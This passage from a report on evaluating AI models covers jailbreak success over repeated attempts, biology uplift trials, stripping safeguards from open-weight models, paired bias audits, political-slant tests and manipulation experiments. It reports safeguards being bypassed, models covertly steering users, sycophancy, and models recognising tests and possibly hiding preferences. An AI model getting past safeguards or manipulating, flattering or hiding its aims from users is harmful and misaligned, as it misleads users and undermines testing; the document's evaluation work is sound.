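1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.986^100, or about 76%, for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1 − 0.943^100, or about 99.7%, for Gemini 4 Neon. With only ten attempts, the figures would be 13% and 44%. So a safeguard that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying, and the gap between two models depends on the number of attempts.

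The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because a model may consistently comply with some requests more often than others. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra complies 14% of the time with a tenth of the requests and never with the rest. Its average is still 1.4%, but an attacker who makes the same request 100 times will almost certainly succeed if that request is in the first group and will never succeed otherwise. The overall chance of success is then about 10%, rather than 76%.

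In Arena's tests, repeating a dangerous request made models more likely to comply at least once, but much less so than if the runs had been independent. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the most compliant of the 15 models, complied in 44.2% of runs. With five independent runs per request, it should have complied at least once with about 95% of the requests, but the actual figure was 68.3%, as 凤凰网 reports. Across all 15 models, the average compliance rate rose from 15% for a single run to 28.8% for at least one of five runs.

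Real attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts, because they learn from earlier attempts. GAO's covert testers triggered safeguards every time and still got around them. On the other hand, a developer may suspend the account after the tenth attempt, preventing the other ninety.

Attackers' results also vary. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 entrants had any success, averaging about 133 successes each, so the success rate per message describes neither the typical entrant nor the best ones. Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so the results don't separate skill from persistence.

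The 76% and 99.7% are therefore best treated as a warning about small percentages, not as forecasts. Testers can avoid much of the problem by repeating each request and reporting how often at least one attempt worked, as Arena did.

### Uplift trials

None of these tests measures uplift. To measure it, researchers have to give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. The control group can still use a search engine, because an attacker would have one anyway.

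By early 2025 there was good reason to run such a trial. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), but answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience that summer. It randomly assigned about half of them to use the internet plus AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the rest to use the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the design. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers publicly registered the trial before it began,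 and their statistical analysis before they learned which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three times in four.

The trial doesn't show that AI fails to help novices in a laboratory, because so few people finished that it could have missed even a fairly large benefit. There were also hints of a benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller comparisons, though it describes this only as a positive trend.

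The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, was one of the funders. Developers might well welcome a finding of no uplift. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the advance registration made it harder for anyone to adjust the analysis to suit them.

A second trial had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices work on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

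The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues tested tasks that end with a correct answer on a screen, while the Active Site participants also had to keep cells alive and handle equipment they had barely seen before. Many people would attribute the difference to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from experience.

That is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations that Active Site's participants had with the models. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, including recommending the wrong materials and the wrong method. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The laboratory trial is still the best evidence here about physical work, but its findings apply to the models of mid-2025, not to current ones.

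Uplift trials generally take too long to inform release decisions. Active Site finished its sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and developers don't wait that long between releases. Developers deciding whether to launch a model will usually have to rely on faster tests, and use trials to check whether those tests predict anything. Some developers have run their own trials. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, listed one on acquiring bioweapons among Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The institute found no reported tests for biological or chemical dangers for DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 or GLM-4.

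### Open-weight models

Refusal tests make sense when the developer controls the safeguards. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, change how it generates replies, or run it without filters. The developer can't suspend that person's account or repair copies already downloaded.

Even without such changes, open-weight models tend to do badly. In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 hacking prompts, each a single message. Oathout and colleagues report that the leading open-weight model gave harmful help 44% of the time, while the best two closed models did so less than 1% of the time. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and got past its safeguards between 98% and 100% of the time in every field. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reports that a publicly available jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged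 on the new one.

Some open-weight models refuse much more often than others. In Arena's test, Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, against 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. This comparison is useful to a business choosing a model for its customer service page. It is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker can remove Inkling's refusals too.

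Comparisons between open and closed models can also mislead. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with the developers' filters in place, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters. This setup is fairly close to what a motivated attacker would face. But a company that adds good filters to an open-weight model may have a much safer product than the score suggests.

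A better test for an open-weight model starts by removing the safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before its release. Testers can then measure what the stripped model can do and how much it would add to existing open-weight models. If it provides serious uplift, a high refusal rate in the original is little reassurance. Testers need to do this before release because the developer can't take the model back afterwards.

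### Who sells these tests

Scale AI sells tests for hacking misuse to AI developers, other businesses and public bodies. Others in this market include Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, and Gray Swan, which has paid more than $1 million in prizes to entrants in its public contests. Larger consultancies also take part. The Future of Life Institute lists Deloitte as having done expert red teaming on biological and chemical risks for Claude Opus 4. Smaller firms can supply specialists. FAR.AI found its reviewers for weapons and hacking requests through Nemesys Insights and Cyber Sierra.

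A testing company has an interest in finding enough problems to justify another contract, and also in not embarrassing its clients. The public comparisons aren't fully free of conflicts of interest either. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build AI models, to develop the list of harms that accompanies its index. It also had support from Gray Swan and Scale AI, which both sell tests. It would be hard to write a sensible list without expertise like theirs, but all four companies have a commercial stake in which harms it includes.

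## Testing for bias against groups and political slant

Deciding whether an answer is biased often takes judgement. A paired test requires less judgement, because the tester only checks whether the model's answer changes when an applicant's name does, without having to decide whether the applicant deserves an interview.

### How a paired test works

The tester first writes a realistic case, such as a job application or a patient's notes, and makes it a close call. If an applicant is so strong that the model always accepts them, changing the name won't change the decision, even if the model is biased. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain. In a pilot, the notes included the patient's own rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. Young and Matthews removed the rating because copying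 it would also hide any bias.

The tester then copies the case and changes one feature. Testers often change the name because real documents contain names and a name doesn't make the purpose of the test obvious. But a name also suggests things like age and social class, so the tester needs several for each group. In the pain study, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker, and it nearly disappeared when the comparison used the other, Todd Walsh. A tester who had used only Greg Baker might have reported a bias against White men.

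Everything except that one feature has to match, and even careful researchers can get this wrong. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) saw what looked like a large penalty for Black job applicants after they reworded their instructions. Their schedule had accidentally paired the Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those paired with White names. The penalty disappeared when they compared comparable applications.

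When testers show a model several candidates at once, they shuffle the order, because models can favour whoever comes first. When they show candidates one at a time, they use a separate conversation for each so that one answer can't influence the next.

The tester also needs to repeat some prompts unchanged. Mistral's Ministral 3 gave a different pain rating about 35% of the time when Young and Matthews repeated the question. They call this rate the noise floor. If changing the patient's name changes the answer no more often than repeating the question does, there is little reason to think the name caused the change.

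Finally, the tester compares the answers within each pair. Most pairs usually get the same answer twice. The evidence of bias comes from the pairs with different answers, and from how many of them differ in each direction.

### From employers to models

Economists developed this method to study human employers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, trace it to a study that Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with typically White names got 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points.

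Gao and colleagues applied the method to AI models. They took 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, making 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Fourteen models from eight developers played the part of a hiring manager and answered yes or no to giving each applicant a phone interview. A human recruiter would probably notice two identical applications, but the models judged each applicant separately.

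OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names, a wider gap than Kline and his co-authors had found among employers. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no detectable gap.

The other developers' models fit this pattern fairly well. None of the 13 models released since the start of 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models Gao and colleagues tested. Results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

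Gao and colleagues find their results consistent with the explanation that developers overcorrected an old bias and then got the balance right. That may well be true, but only one of their 14 models dates from 2023, and the neat progression comes from three OpenAI models, two of them small. The models also had to answer in one word without reasoning first, which a company screening real applicants might not require.

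A model with an average gap of zero could still favour White names for some jobs and Black names for others, so an employer should test the jobs it advertises. There is also legal pressure to do so. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to nearly all of the largest American companies, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

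### How many pairs a test needs

Small gaps are easy to miss. Suppose that a tester runs 24,000 pairs, and the model gives both applicants the same answer in all but 1,200 of them. (These counts are invented.) In 673 pairs it says yes only to the applicant with the Black name, and in 527 only to the one with the White name. Call these counts *b* and *c*, and the total number of pairs *n*. The gap is

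(*b* − *c*) / *n* = (673 − 527) / 24,000, or 0.61 percentage points.

The 95% interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, is the measured gap plus or minus

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = 1.96 × √1,199 / 24,000, or 0.28 points.

The true gap is therefore probably between 0.33 and 0.89 points, and the tester can be fairly confident that it isn't zero. Gao and colleagues use a standard check called McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that got the same answer twice:

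(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 145² / 1,200, or about 17.5.

If the model treated the names alike, a figure above 3.84 would occur less than one time in 20, so 17.5 is strong evidence that it treats them differently.

If the tester runs only 500 pairs, about 25 would get different answers at the same rates, with perhaps 14 favouring the Black name and 11 the White name. The measured gap is still about 0.6 points, but the margin of error is about ±2 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 1.4 points in favour of White names to 2.6 points in favour of Black names, and the McNemar figure drops to 0.16. The tester could truthfully report finding no significant bias, even though the test had little chance of detecting a bias of this size.

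Reducing the margin of error to 0.61 points takes about 5,200 pairs, and even then the test would miss a real gap of that size about half the time. With about 10,500 pairs, it would detect the gap four times out of five. These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues' pairs weren't fully independent, because each advert appeared in four of them, so they repeated the analysis counting each advert as a single observation and reached the same conclusions.

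A gap of 0.61 percentage points amounts to about six interviews per thousand applicants. That is hard to notice in one office, but it adds up if the same model screens applicants for hundreds of companies.

### Advice about pain

American studies have repeatedly found that doctors treat pain less thoroughly in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in White patients. A model trained on medical text written by those doctors might do the same, and researchers found such differences in GPT-2 and GPT-3.

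In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models, some of them under different settings, such as step-by-step reasoning on and off. They used six cases they had drafted with an AI model's help and 50 a clinician had written for an earlier study. Each case appeared with eight patients, covering four races and both sexes. Sometimes the notes stated the patient's race and sex, and sometimes they only implied them through a name and, in the clinician's cases, pronouns. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man with the same symptoms.

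They made 1,386 comparisons, enough that some would have looked significant by chance alone. None remained significant after they corrected for this. On the clinician's cases, no patient's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. Six differences remained significant under a more lenient correction, which covered one model's results at a time. In all six, a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more opioids than the White man.

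The results for opioids are less reassuring. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. In their larger study, which was more precise, they still couldn't exclude differences of over 10 points in a few comparisons.

Answers varied far more from model to model than from patient to patient within any one model. The share of answers that gave the White man the high dose of an opioid ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. Differences in the software that ran the models may explain some of this variation. Still, a hospital concerned about unequal treatment should probably pay even more attention to which model it buys.

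Young and Matthews acknowledge that they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first results, used only one version of the instructions, and didn't register their analysis in advance or have a clinician review the six cases they drafted. But the answers from commercial services cost them less than $15, so a hospital could easily repeat the test with its own notes and settings.

### When the format matters as much as the name

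Researchers have often reached opposite conclusions about the same models. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits, mostly of hiring. Two found that models favoured women or ethnic minorities, four found the reverse, and two found bias in both directions.

Lukk suspected that the question format was responsible, and gave 14 models appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education. When rating appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, the models scored Black applicants 0.09 points higher than White ones. When ranking appeals side by side, they placed Asian applicants slightly behind White ones.

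Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among several applicants. When the appeals differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model always split the money equally. Another version disguised the racial comparison by also giving the applicants different stories, and the average gap between White applicants and other groups rose from $36 to $121. The reason for needing help had a much larger effect. People whose troubles had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people whose own choices had caused them.

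Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether the reversal between rating and ranking also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and chose their main test in advance. The reversal did not appear, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Black job applicants had a slight advantage in the ratings, about half the size of the one Lukk found. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's for hiring, but not for lending or triage. They also let the models give tied ranks, so a reversal might still appear if a model has to put one candidate first.

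The order in which candidates were listed also affected their rankings. Those at the top of the list gained 0.11 places on average. On a common scale, this was about twice the largest estimated effect of race or sex, although the estimates are too imprecise to show that it was really larger. A tester who always listed the White candidate first could easily mistake this effect for racial bias.

The models also nearly always recognised undisguised tests, in which they ranked identical applications under different names. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them the request again and asked what it was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so every time when given a list of possible purposes. But the list seems to have prompted some of those answers, because the models also chose "fairness test" for 74% of disguised comparisons in which race and sex didn't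 vary. When the models answered in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised tests of race.

A model that ranks all candidates equally may have recognised the test and be hiding a preference, or it may simply treat otherwise identical applications as equal. The five models also gave equal ranks to every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, which suggests the second explanation. Either way, ranking such applications side by side shows almost nothing about how a model will treat real candidates, whose applications are never identical.

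Vohra and Ravikiran checked that their disguised test could detect bias by planting artificial gaps in the rankings and measuring them. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell a gap of 0.10 from zero. Anyone who reports finding no bias should be able to say how large a bias their test would have caught.

### Political slant

The simplest way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire and place its answers on a left-right scale. But *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports that a model's position can change with the wording of the questions, the language and the answer format. Developers have instead built tests from the kinds of requests users make.

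Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One request might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of a policy, and its partner for an essay against it. Other pairs ask for stories, jokes, analysis or the model's own view. A judge model scores whether both sides got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score for even-handedness.

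The published scores are for models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. It ran its own models with the standing instructions used on its website, which tell Claude to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can noticeably change the results, so their absence may partly explain GPT-5's lower score. In the system card for its newer Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports results on bias and integrity similar to those of its earlier models.

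OpenAI doesn't compare two answers with each other. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each written in five versions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A judge model looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
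- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for two older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI says that the GPT-5 models of October 2025 scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity score above zero. The models showed little bias on neutral questions, and more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

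OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers in actual use show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so this figure doesn't measure how often the political ones are slanted.

### Can an AI judge recognise bias?

Both companies used their own models as judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic and GPT-5 at OpenAI. A judge with a political lean may rate answers that share that lean as balanced. It may also give higher scores to answers from its own developer's models.

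Anthropic checked part of this by comparing Claude's verdicts on even-handedness with GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92% of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. The models' overall scores were also fairly similar. This doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, since two models that learned from much the same text could make the same mistakes. The judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

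A year later, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found the same disagreement in *Clash of Languages*, which adapted Anthropic's method and had three judge models grade the same 2,419 pairs of answers. Gemini 3 Flash rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and GPT-5.4 mini 97.2%, a larger difference than the one between first and fifth place in Anthropic's comparison. The researchers read 12 of the disputed pairs themselves and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of these pairs, the tested model had listed the arguments the user wanted and then rebutted each one, and GPT-5.4 mini had counted this as help.

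The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other judges did. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini didn't favour their own answers, so self-grading isn't always a problem, but testers have to check for it. All three judges rated the answers on gender, immigration and climate change least even-handed, so the pattern across topics is more trustworthy than any single score.

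*PoliticsBench* (2026) also offers some direct evidence that judge models have a political slant. Three of them scored a left-wing answer, a right-wing answer and a balanced one, with positive numbers for left and negative for right. The average scores were 50.1, −62.3 and 15.5, so the judges placed the balanced answer a little to the left. But this was only one answer, and it may really have leaned left.

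Testers can reduce these problems without giving up AI judges. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat opposing countries in international conflicts, used Claude as its main judge because no Anthropic model was under test. It also had the judges rescore some answers with the countries' names hidden, which made little difference, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. People are still the best check on a judge model, but they have political views too, so a panel should include people from both sides.

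### The Washington Post's test and a rerun

In 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and classified each answer by whether it gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
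| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 questions. If so, Claude and Grok differ by a single answer, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is much too large to dismiss, even with so few questions.

The Post had also told the models to write at a ninth-grade reading level and use no more than 30 words, which left little room for a second point of view. A critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with the same instructions got similar results. Without the word limit, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% for GPT-5.5 and about 17% for Claude. Without any of the instructions, it fell to 34% and 9%.

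The critic then dropped questions on which one side's supposed answer was unpopular even with its own voters, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. GPT-5.5's share fell to about 16%, and Claude's to zero. This last step is more debatable than the others because it changes what the test measures as well as removing some unfair questions. A sceptic could say the critic threw out the questions GPT-5.5 did worst on.

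Under a stricter scoring method, which considered the evidence, framing and conclusions of each answer, about two-thirds of GPT-5.5's answers were still at least somewhat left of centre, though mostly only moderately, compared with about 16% of Claude's. The judges for this rerun were newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of the two models under test, although the critic also checked samples by hand.

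The rerun shows that the Post's headline figures depend heavily on its instructions. But the word limit can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini included both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit. The most reasonable conclusion is that GPT-5.5 did lean left, and that the Post's method made the lean look much more one-sided than an ordinary user would have found it.

### Language, real decisions and the user's own history

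Even a well-designed test in English may not show how models respond in other languages. Amayuelas and colleagues asked 11 models to write for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages. They measured where each neutral text fell between the two one-sided ones. The language of the request explained about five times as much of the consistent variation as the choice of model did. The effect of language differed from topic to topic, so no language made models more conservative in general.

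However, only 12% of the variation was consistent. The rest was among requests on the same topic in the same language, mostly because the researchers had worded them differently. A test with one wording per topic therefore has little value.

Abstract questions can also produce different results from practical ones. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire with 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models came out left of centre. But when they voted on real Swiss referendum proposals, they agreed most with centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like a tendency to reject change than a political position.

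Most tests also use a model that has no information about the user, while a chatbot may store months of conversation. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton had 160 people put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that with memory on the answers moved towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small shift. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to people who wanted voting advice.

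The shift is too small to worry about in a single answer. It matters for testing because a chatbot could lean towards Democrats' views when talking to Democrats and Republicans' views when talking to Republicans, and still look neutral on average.

### What "unbiased" means

These tests define an unbiased model differently, so a model can pass one and fail another. Suppose a user asks for an essay in favour of stricter immigration rules. Anthropic's main measure compares how well the model writes that essay with how well it writes the opposite one, so adding a paragraph of objections would lower the score if the opposite essay had none. The Post's definition counts an answer with only one side's arguments as slanted. OpenAI's rules allow a one-sided essay here because the user asked for one, but would penalise the same essay as a reply to a neutral question.

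The standards also conflict on how to treat refusals. In Amayuelas and colleagues' version of the Anthropic test, a model that declines both requests in a pair counts as consistent, so a model that never discussed politics would get a perfect score. OpenAI's rules, however, count refusing without a good reason as a form of bias.

If the evidence on a question strongly supports one side, an accurate answer will score as slanted on any test that rewards giving both sides equal space. In the Post's test, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour of conquering territory. The Post's scoring rewards that, but many readers would not consider it good judgement.

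Tests of bias against groups mostly avoid this problem, because few people think a name should affect an applicant's chances. But a difference in how a model treats groups isn't always unfair. A doctor has good reason to consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain, and a model that ignored the patient's sex would give worse advice.

| Type of test | The model counts as unbiased if | A model could pass even if |
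|---|---|---|
| Résumé and pain audits | Changing the name, race or sex doesn't change the average answer | It favours different groups in different kinds of case |
| Paired political requests (Anthropic's approach) | Both sides get equally good help | It argues equally well for a well-supported claim and a false one |
| List of faults (OpenAI's approach) | It covers legitimate views fairly, keeps its opinions to itself and doesn't dismiss or inflame the user | Its developer has a slanted idea of which views are legitimate |
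| Counting the sides (the Post's approach) | It gives arguments from both left and right | It always ends up preferring the same side |
| Political questionnaire | Its answers average out near the centre | It holds extreme views that cancel out |
| Same question from different users | Everyone gets the same answer | Everyone gets the same slanted answer |

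## Testing for manipulation

A chatbot can give a one-sided answer without manipulating the user. If it argues openly for a policy, the user can check its reasons and reject them. Testers looking for manipulation therefore have to examine how a model influences people, as well as which way it pushes them.

### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by their effect on the person's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its aim, and succeeds only if the reasons withstand scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

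Suppose someone asks a shop's chatbot whether to buy an extended warranty for a washing machine. Explaining what repairs cost and how often the machine breaks down is rational persuasion. Falsely claiming that the offer ends tonight is deception, which is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A chatbot can also manipulate without saying anything false, by making the customer feel guilty about a family with no clean clothes. Sycophancy is a little different because the model usually has no aim of its own. It praises whatever the customer was already inclined to do, and the customer stops thinking about the decision.

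The hard cases are those where the chatbot tells only part of the truth. If it lists only the real advantages of the warranty, it has told no lies. But *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats a hidden aim as a central feature of manipulation, so the same list looks much worse if the shop has told the model to sell warranties and the customer believes the advice is neutral.

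Manipulation can do two kinds of harm. Process harm is the disrespect of trying to bypass someone's judgement, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes their mind or behaviour and is worse off for it. The EU's AI Act mostly addresses outcomes, since it bans manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Testers have a practical reason to examine the process too, because before release they can observe a model's behaviour much more easily than its effect on the public. Propensity (how often the model tries to manipulate) is a proxy for process harm, and efficacy (how far people change their minds or behaviour) is a proxy for outcome harm.

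### Fixed prompts

The simplest test is to send every model the same prompts and score the replies. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts written to provoke six "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own intentions. The six are favouring the developer's products, fostering a false friendship to keep the user, sycophancy, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Three judge models scored the replies of 14 models and detected dark patterns in 48% of conversations on average, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

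All 14 models tested are now old, and the 48% figure was hard to interpret even when it was new. It includes harmful content, which belongs with dangerous advice because the user asked for it. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, but some of it may just be bad summarising. Sycophancy was the least common, at 13%. The prompts were also designed to provoke these behaviours, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversations.

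Each prompt got a single reply, so the test could not detect pressure that builds up over a conversation. It also left out the private instructions that developers add to their own chatbots, and it could not measure whether a reply would influence anyone.

Newer tests use more varied situations, and their results are less consistent. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that the ranking of models on one task did not carry over to others. The highest rates of manipulation appeared only when the instructions explicitly permitted it. A claim that one model is "the most manipulative" therefore needs evidence from several tasks.

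### Simulated users

To test longer conversations cheaply, researchers have a second model play the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models through 1,000 four-turn scenarios on topics such as shopping advice and emotional support. The tested model received an objective that the simulated user couldn't see. A judge model read the tested model's private reasoning as well as its replies, and scored 15 manipulative strategies from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. GPT-5.4 is about as capable as those four but scored lower, so manipulation doesn't simply increase with ability.

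Yue and colleagues also scored how well the simulated user resisted. Resistance fell as the assistant became more manipulative, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This is weaker evidence that manipulation works than the number suggests, because GPT-4o played every user and also served as the judge. The result may mostly reflect how GPT-4o portrays a manipulated person. The correlation also compares 65 averages, which hide the variation among individual conversations.

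Simulated users can differ from real people in ways that affect manipulation tests. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) had models write the user's next message in real ChatGPT conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulated user, a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It responded mostly to whether the assistant was correct, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. A simulated user that checks facts like this is a poor substitute for someone who can be flattered or frightened. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users, so testers should check each simulator before relying on it.

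*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulators consistently gave more positive feedback than the people did, and those built on more capable models weren't always more lifelike.

### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, but they are the only direct way to measure how effective manipulation is. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published nine such experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 participants. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in each of three countries, the UK, the US and India.

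Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, a stronger one and one with fewer risks.

The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups of roughly equal size:

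- The control group read a set of cards that favoured one side.
- A second group talked to Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
- A third group talked to Gemini after it had been told to pursue its covert goal with specific manipulative tactics.

The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also use some of their bonus payment to donate to a campaign group in the policy experiments, invest in a fund in the finance experiments, or get a trial of the supplement in the health experiments. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained at the end.

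The percentages below come from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers people who started opposed to the promoted side and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Became much surer" covers those who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a covert goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
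| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became much surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: gave money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became much surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became much surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
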